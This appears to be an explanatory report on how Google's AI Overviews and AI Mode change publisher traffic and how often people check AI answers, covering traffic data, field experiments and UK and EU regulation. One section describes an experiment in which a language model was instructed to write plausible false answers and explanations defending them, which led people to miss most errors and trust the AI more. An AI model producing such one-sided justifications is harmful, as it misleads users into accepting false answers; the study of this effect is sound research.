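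The decline has since steepened. In September, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported a 40% annual fall. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the period as July 2025 to July 2026 and says the decline was twice as steep as in the year before. If the same sites lost 20% in the first year and 40% in the second, they kept 48% of their original search visits (0.8 × 0.6).

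Individual publishers and trade bodies report very different losses. Ziff Davis, a large publisher, put its loss of organic visits from Google at about 37% in November 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). In July, AOP, a British trade body, projected that Google search traffic to eight leading publishers would halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). But in a mid-2025 survey by the trade body Digital Content Next, the median publisher had lost only 10% over eight weeks compared with a year earlier. Xu and colleagues, who cite that survey, note that twice as many publishers reported a decline as a gain.

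Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their visits from search engines over two years. Medium-sized sites lost 47%, and those with more than 100,000 daily views lost 22%. Other outlets made the losses sound worse when they repeated these figures. 9to5Google's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* presents the same percentages as losses from Google alone in a single year.

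### Why the starting month matters

The Reuters Institute's comparison starts in November 2024, when the United States held a presidential election and people were reading a lot of news. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that worldwide Google traffic to publishers fell 21% when measured from May 2023. If both figures describe the same sites, Google Search sent them about 18% more visits in November 2024 than in May 2023, even though AI Overviews had been a standard part of Google in the United States for six months.

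*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that total visits to top American news sites peaked in the same month, at about 68 million, and had fallen 30% to 47.6 million by August 2026. These totals include visits that did not come from search.

Some well-known traffic losses are measured from an even earlier date. Business Insider lost 55% of its organic search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Most Google users had never seen an AI Overview during the first two of those years.

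Publishers' total traffic has held up much better than their search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across its network fell about 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat considers this drop normal after a year with many elections. Visits from emails, apps and private messages rose from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

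### Whether clicks from Google are stable

In August 2025, Google said total clicks were "relatively stable", which seems hard to reconcile with these losses. But that month, Chartbeat data on 565 American and British news sites appeared to support the claim. Search supplied 19% of their traffic in July 2025, little changed since early 2019. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) described this as the first data to support Google's position.

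The 19% figure was weak support because, as Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* points out, it counts Google Discover as search. Discover is a feed of suggested articles on phones, and by then it was sending these publishers more visits than Google's results pages were. Growth in Discover could therefore have hidden a decline in visits from the results pages.

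Search's share of a site's traffic is also a poor guide to the number of visits it sends. If a site gets 190 of its 1,000 daily visits from search, and visits from every source then halve, search still supplies 19% of the traffic but only 95 visits. The same problem affects figures that look bad for Google. In *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (2026), Southern warns that a lower share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer visits.

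Google and the publishers may both be right, because Google was describing clicks to all websites and Chartbeat measures only its clients. Google said at the time that people were moving towards forums and videos. A study by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence for this, as it found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Google's statement also came near the start of the twelve months in which publishers' losses were steepest, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

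### English Wikipedia compared with other languages

Wikipedia's figures make it easier to separate the effect of AI Overviews from other influences on traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site and raised concerns about its traffic in October 2025, publishes how many visits each article gets from search engines. The same article often exists in several languages, so its traffic can be compared across them.

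*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, compares English and German Wikipedia articles, using the fact that Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different places. Americans got them by default in May 2024, but people in the European Union didn't get them until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while 77% of German Wikipedia's comes from Germany. The German articles therefore give some idea of how traffic to the English ones would have changed without AI Overviews.

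The method is called difference-in-differences, and the published averages for 499,927 matched articles are enough to follow it.

| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Share kept | 84.3% | 89.2% |

After AI Overviews launched in the United States, English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits. German articles kept 89.2%, having lost visits for reasons unrelated to the launch. If English articles would also have kept 89.2% without AI Overviews, they received 84.3 ÷ 89.2 = 94.5% of the visits they would otherwise have had. AI Overviews therefore reduced their search visits by an estimated 5.5%.

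Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also get a loss of 5.45% from their regression, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 8%, and a loss of 4.82% when they use French articles as the comparison. They estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. Traffic to the English articles fell by almost 16%, and someone who looked at those articles alone might have blamed AI Overviews for the whole fall.

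The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that English and German visits would have changed by the same percentage if Google had never launched AI Overviews. Nobody can observe whether that is true. For example, English readers might have taken up chatbots faster than German readers in 2024, in which case the 5.45% would include visits lost to ChatGPT. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) found signs that people do leave Wikipedia for ChatGPT when the two offer similar content. But the American election could have hidden part of the loss by sending more people to English articles.

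Seasonal differences could also distort the result. The data begin only five months before the launch, so the study compares winter and early spring with the rest of the year. If English readers cut back more than German readers every summer, that would look like an effect of AI Overviews.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the assumption in several ways. When they pretended that the launch had happened in March 2024, they found no significant effect, as they should have. They also calculated that the result would become uncertain if the trends drifted apart by more than about 40% of the largest pre-launch change for German, and 35% for French. That margin is small, since a drift half as large as one that had already occurred would leave open the possibility of no effect.

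A comparison with Japanese articles, which ended before Google launched AI Overviews in Japan that August, gave a loss of 16.5%. The Japanese readership is very different, and the study treats this result only as support for the direction of the effect. Still, three comparisons that give 5%, 5% and 17% suggest that the choice of language matters a good deal. The field experiment also found that AI Overviews reduce visits, so the direction seems fairly secure, but the size doesn't. (Papers written before the study's October 2026 revision, including Xu and colleagues' audit, quote its result as about 15%.)

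The 5.45% decline is also an average that includes many people who never saw an AI Overview. If Americans made 40% of search visits and accounted for the whole decline, their visits fell by about 14%. The American decline was probably smaller, because Google launched AI Overviews in other countries during the same months.

### From one search to all traffic

In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from a random group of people and found that an Overview cuts clicks to outside websites by about 38% on the searches where it appears. Websites lose a smaller share of their total visits from Google, because most clicks come from searches without an Overview. Agarwal and Sen also published two-week totals that show this smaller effect, covering the 713 people in the two main groups who stayed to the end. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

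| Average per person over two weeks | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 98.06 | 93.01 |
| Clicks on searches with an AI Overview | 15.95 | 23.51 |
| Clicks on other searches | 35.42 | 36.60 |
| All outside clicks | 51.37 | 60.11 |
| Clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Hiding the AI Overviews added an average of 7.56 clicks per person on the searches that would have had one. People in the normal group made an average of 51.37 clicks, so without AI Overviews they would have made 58.93. The AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by 13%, though allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 7% to 18%.

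The effect looks larger in clicks per search. Across all searches, Agarwal and Sen report an average of 0.52 clicks when AI Overviews were visible and 0.64 when they were hidden, so the visible group's average was 19% lower. (The table shows 0.65 because it leaves out people who dropped out.) The gap is wider because the hidden group made about five fewer searches and 1.18 more clicks on searches that never had an AI Overview. Both differences raise that group's clicks per search, and both could easily be due to chance.

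The 13% figure leaves out those 1.18 clicks, but it may be a little low, because if the hidden group happened to search less, it also had fewer chances to click. People in the normal group saw an AI Overview on about 42 searches each. At 0.23 lost clicks per search, each person lost nearly ten clicks, or 16% of the total. The loss therefore seems to be between 13% and 19% of all clicks, and it would grow if Google showed AI Overviews on more searches.

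This makes it hard to attribute a 40% fall in a single year to AI Overviews alone. The experiment compares people who had AI Overviews with people who had none, but AI Overviews were already affecting publishers in July 2025. Only changes since then, such as AI Overviews appearing on more searches, could have added to the next year's losses. News sites may differ from the average website, and the experiment didn't cover phones. But Google mostly keeps AI Overviews off hard news, which should protect news sites somewhat.

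Other changes could have reduced publishers' traffic. Tobitt reports that visits from Google Discover also fell by 21% in the year to November 2025. An answer on the results page can't directly explain that fall, because people don't type questions into Discover. UCLA Anderson Review describes how people who adopt chatbots make fewer web searches. Padilla and colleagues found that they also browse smaller websites less, so small publishers might have lost the most even if Google had never introduced AI Overviews. Google also sometimes changes its ranking, which can reduce a site's visits even when the total number of clicks stays the same.

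### How an average can change when nobody's habits do

Marketing agencies usually report click-through rates instead of visits. These can also mislead, because the average rate can change when the mix of searches changes. Suppose 10% of people click a result when they search for a fried-rice recipe, and 2% do when they ask how long cooked rice keeps. With 100 searches of each kind, the average click-through rate is 6%. If the number of storage questions then triples, the average falls to 4%, even though the rate for each kind of search is the same as before.

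Something like this may have happened in Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), an agency's analysis of 53 brands. Seer looked at searches where the AI Overview cited the brand's website. (An impression is one appearance of a link on a results page.)

| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15.8 million | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33.1 million | 400,271 | 1.21% |
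| November | 39.5 million | 301,783 | 0.76% |

The click-through rate halved in October, but the brands got slightly more clicks than in September because their links appeared twice as often. Seer Interactive suggests that Google may have begun citing the brands for more queries, but couldn't confirm it. In November the brands did lose visitors, as clicks fell by a quarter.

The rate later recovered, rising from 1.3% in December to 2.4% in February 2026 across all searches with an AI Overview. People are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in two months, so the more likely reason is a change in the queries or in Google's page.

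On informational searches without an AI Overview, the click-through rate rose from 2.93% to 3.97% during 2025. Seer Interactive's best guess is that AI Overviews had taken over the quick questions, leaving searches by people who were more likely to click. That is plausible in general, but it doesn't fit the agency's method very well. Seer checked each query for an AI Overview only once and applied the result to every month, so no query could move between groups. A change in how often people searched for each query could also have changed the group's average. Because Seer checked only once, some searches counted as having an AI Overview in early 2025 may not have had one yet.

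### How much lost checking the figures allow

The Reuters Institute expects AI Overviews to most affect sites that offer lifestyle and practical content, such as weather, TV guides and horoscopes. Few people visit these sites to check a claim, so many of the lost visits were probably for reading or shopping.

Lost visits to hard news are even weaker evidence of whether people check AI answers, because most hard news searches show no AI Overview to check.

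In Chartbeat's data, chatbots send news sites an average of 4.8 page views per article, compared with 8.6 for health sites and 10.6 for home and garden sites. Chartbeat takes this to mean that chatbots bring up many news articles for fact-checking and context, and that readers leave once they have their answer. A simpler explanation is that news sites publish far more articles and people stop reading most of them within days, which lowers the average. Chatbots supply less than 1% of all page views, too few to make up for visits lost from search.

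Some checking may have moved to places that figures for visits from Google don't cover. For example, someone who doubts an AI answer about a medicine might go straight to a health site they know, or ask a friend who sends them a link.

Traffic figures put a rough upper limit on how many fewer checks people make by opening websites. In the field experiment, an AI Overview removed about 23 clicks per 100 searches. That would mean about 23 fewer checks if every lost click had been a check, or about two fewer if one in ten had been. The limit is rough because AI Overviews may also lead some people to open pages they would otherwise have ignored, and those new visits would hide some of the lost ones.

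Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Wikipedia lost search traffic, and that any visits from citations in AI answers were too few to make up for the loss. AI answers cite Wikipedia more often than almost any other site, so its search traffic could have held steady or even grown if most readers had followed the citations to check what they read.

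## Whether a different layout would lead more people to check

Few people follow the citation links in an AI answer, which may be partly due to how Google arranges the page. Researchers have tested hardly any other layouts on real results pages, so most of this table is a judgement based on related experiments.

| Change | Looking | Clicking | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the answer down | More time on the results above it | Probably more clicks on those results | People have something to compare the answer with when they reach it |
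| Fold the answer | More results on the first screen | Possibly more clicks on results | Snippets are easier to compare, but the fold may hide a qualification |
| Show sources without a tap | More people see the source names | Perhaps a few more citation clicks | Little change unless people open the sources |
| Put a link beside each claim | More attention to single claims | Perhaps more citation clicks | The right source is quicker to find |
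| Mark uncertain passages | Attention moves to the marked text, or away from it | More clicks if there is a source to open | People know where a check is most useful |
| Let users switch the answer off | Only the results are left to look at | More clicks on results | No AI answer to check, though the page they open may be wrong too |

Moving the answer down would probably make it less influential. In the raw-milk experiment, a summary in the middle of the page shifted attitudes about 60% as much as one at the top. Agarwal and Sen found no loss of clicks when the AI Overview was lower on the page, although Google chose which searches had that layout. But people who find a satisfactory result above the answer may believe that result without comparing it with anything else.

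Collapsing part of the answer would let people compare it with the results without scrolling, but it could hide the most important qualification. Google has recently been showing more answers in full instead.

A link beside each claim would save readers the most work. In the largest audit, an average AI Overview made about 13 claims and a typical one cited eight pages. A reader who doubts one claim and has only a list of sources may need to open several pages to find the one that covers it.

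Marking uncertain passages has had mixed results. In the vehicle experiment, it led people to ask again, but Li and Aral's participants spent less time on answers with marked claims.

### When the answer takes over the page

AI Mode gives the AI answer even more room. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension redirected every Google search by 295 of their 1,065 participants to AI Mode.

| | AI Mode | Normal page | AI Overviews hidden |
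|---|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Zero-click searches | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Satisfaction with Google, out of 5 | about 3 | about 4 | about 4 |

The difference in clicks may be larger than measured, because the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Someone who asked five questions and opened one page would average one click per search in AI Mode, but 0.2 on the normal page.

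Many people in this group didn't stay with AI Mode for the full two weeks. Some uninstalled the extension. Others installed a second one that added "udm=14" to each search address, which makes Google return a plain page of web links. Agarwal and Sen counted the first such search as dropping out, and the AI Mode group dropped out much faster than the others. The researchers recorded 12,507 AI Mode searches, about 42 per person assigned to the group, compared with about 91 per person in the other two groups. Some of that gap exists because they counted each conversation as a single search, but dropout probably explains much of it too.

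Because some people dropped out of AI Mode, we can't tell how much AI Mode itself reduced clicks. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the people who stayed in AI Mode may have been unusual. Suppose half the people in every group usually click 0.36 times per search and the other half 0.68 times. The normal group would average 0.52. If AI Mode changed nobody's habits but drove away all the frequent clickers, those who stayed would average 0.36, as in the table. That is an extreme case, and AI Mode probably does reduce clicks.

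Dropout probably made AI Mode look better in the satisfaction survey, because the people who disliked it most had already left. Those who stayed had about the same trust in AI-generated information as the other groups, even though they were less satisfied with their searches.

The drop in outside clicks might also overstate how much less people check, because people in AI Mode can question an answer by asking a follow-up. But the reply is also written by AI, and people can be poor at catching mistakes with the help of AI-written text.

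### Checking with passages, articles and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of help for judging AI answers. They asked 162 US adults to judge 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were wrong because the researchers had used a language model to write plausible mistakes, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada.

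Each person could open one kind of help. A third got the full article, a third got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the rest got an explanation written by a language model. The researchers told this last group that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes generated arguments against a wrong one.

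| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |
| Confidence in own judgement, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
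| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The shares caught and rejected are calculated from the two rows above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

People caught about as many errors with the passages as with the full article, and took 28% less time. The explanations were faster still, but people who read them missed more than half of the errors. The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had written the answers. None of the tools made people noticeably more confident in their own judgement.

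The small differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but similar averages can hide a failure to catch errors. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have judged 92% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for the full-article group and 84% for the passages group. The explanation group would have scored best overall while accepting false answers more than twice as often as either of the other groups.

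Passages could also make checking worthwhile in more situations. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, then with the times and catch rates in the table, opening the full article is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 21 minutes. Checking the passages is worthwhile when it would waste more than about 14. This ignores the harm of rejecting correct answers, which people did more often with the passages.

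The passages may be less useful for AI Overviews, many of which summarise several points. When the answer was a list or a summary, people judged it more accurately with the full article than with an AI explanation. They were also less accurate with passages than with the article, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues suggest that short passages may leave out information people need.

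The researchers asked everyone to look for errors and excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the help, so the experiment measured how well people check but not whether they would choose to. The explanations were also designed to defend the answer. A model that gave the case for and against it might mislead people less, although Irons and colleagues note that earlier work found this doesn't remove the problem completely.

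### What people can change themselves

Google users can already avoid AI Overviews by choosing the "Web" filter or adding "-AI" to a query, but they have to know about these options and use them for each search. A browser extension that adds "udm=14" to the search URL applies the Web filter automatically. Google's Preferred Sources feature also lets people pick news outlets they want to see more often and labels links to them. This may help people notice a source they know, but it doesn't remove the AI answer.

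It isn't clear how many people use any of these. Agarwal and Sen counted switching to the plain web page as dropping out in every group of their experiment, which gives a hint about that option. People who saw AI Overviews dropped out at about the same rate as people whose AI Overviews were hidden. Their rate should have been higher if many of them had switched to plain web links. Few people seem to have minded AI Overviews enough to switch, whereas many did when AI Mode replaced the whole page.

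An off switch would probably help people who believe AI answers the least, because they have little reason to turn them off. Those who look for the switch are likely to distrust the answers already.

### What regulators have required

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest towards regulating how AI answers show their sources. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on the company. In January 2026 it proposed rules on publishers, fair ranking, data portability and user choice (CMA, 2026).

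The CMA imposed the publisher rules in June and gave Google six months to prepare. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features, both as training material and as a source for individual answers. Google can't lower publishers' ordinary search ranking for opting out. The rules took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw single pages.

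If a site, such as one on food safety, withdraws its content from AI Overviews, Google can no longer use or cite it there, but an AI answer can still appear at the top of the page. The site can still appear in the results below, where it might be a more useful check because the AI answer wasn't based on it. The answer could get worse, though, if Google has to rely on weaker sources.

The same notice also requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and to give people a clear way to reach it. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, one purpose is to let people check whether the content is true.

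Many publishers wanted the CMA to require "prominent" links or set a minimum standard. Google replied that the proposed rule could reduce clicks and force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA decided not to require a particular design, and the final rule allows Google to consider user experience and "design aesthetics". Cards beside the answer, cards below it and links in the text might therefore all comply.

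The CMA also weakened its proposals on accuracy. It dropped a reference to publishing measures of how factual the answers are, partly because only Google would have had to disclose them. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures accuracy, including how it deals with mistakes, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*.

Google must also give publishers data on impressions and clicks from its AI features. It began showing them the click data two days before the rule took effect. The data will help publishers decide whether to withdraw, but they won't learn from it why anyone clicked.

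The other UK rules have less to do with checking. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires objective and non-discriminatory ranking, including in AI features. The user-choice proposals would, in the January version described in SCL's *CMA proposes package of measures to improve Google search services in UK*, require Android phones and the Chrome browser to show a choice of search services. Someone who picked another search engine might still find an AI answer at the top of the page. The CMA consulted on a revised version in September and was still considering the responses in early November, according to Wraight (2026), in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.

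The European Union has so far concentrated on publishers. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of their content. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out that Google had announced in June and planned to offer worldwide. The questionnaire also covered Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, which could change the results page far more than an opt-out would.

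Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July, and by the end of October five French publisher trade groups had also complained to the Commission about lost visits and a lack of control over their content. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement included no traffic figures. The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide revenue.

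The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) ruled against Google in a separate case about search ranking, finding that it favored its own services, including those for shopping, flights and lodging. A fairer ranking could change which links people see, but it wouldn't necessarily make them check an AI answer.

### When better links only reassure people

More prominent links could make people trust AI answers more without making them check more. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust slightly, and bad links raised it about as much as good ones. Few people click citations, so even a small rise in trust could cancel out the benefit of a few more checks.

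Suppose 100 people see a false AI answer, and clearer links lead two more of them to believe it. To offset that, the links would also have to help two more people discover the error. If half of those who open a source notice the error, four more people would have to open one. People currently click a citation in about three of every 100 searches with an AI Overview, so clicks would have to more than double.

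The CMA could miss this problem when it judges its rule. It says it may look at how often AI answers include links and how many they include, or at evidence of whether users trust the answers. All of these could improve without people checking sources any more. The CMA's press release presented proper attribution as a way "to boost consumer trust", but more trust is only useful if the answers are reliable.

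Prominent links may still help people who never click them. Someone who opens a source and finds it contradicts the answer can press the thumbs-down button, and Google may then correct the answer for others. The CMA relied partly on this button when it rejected calls for a formal complaints process, but it acknowledged that publishers can't see the feedback Google collects.
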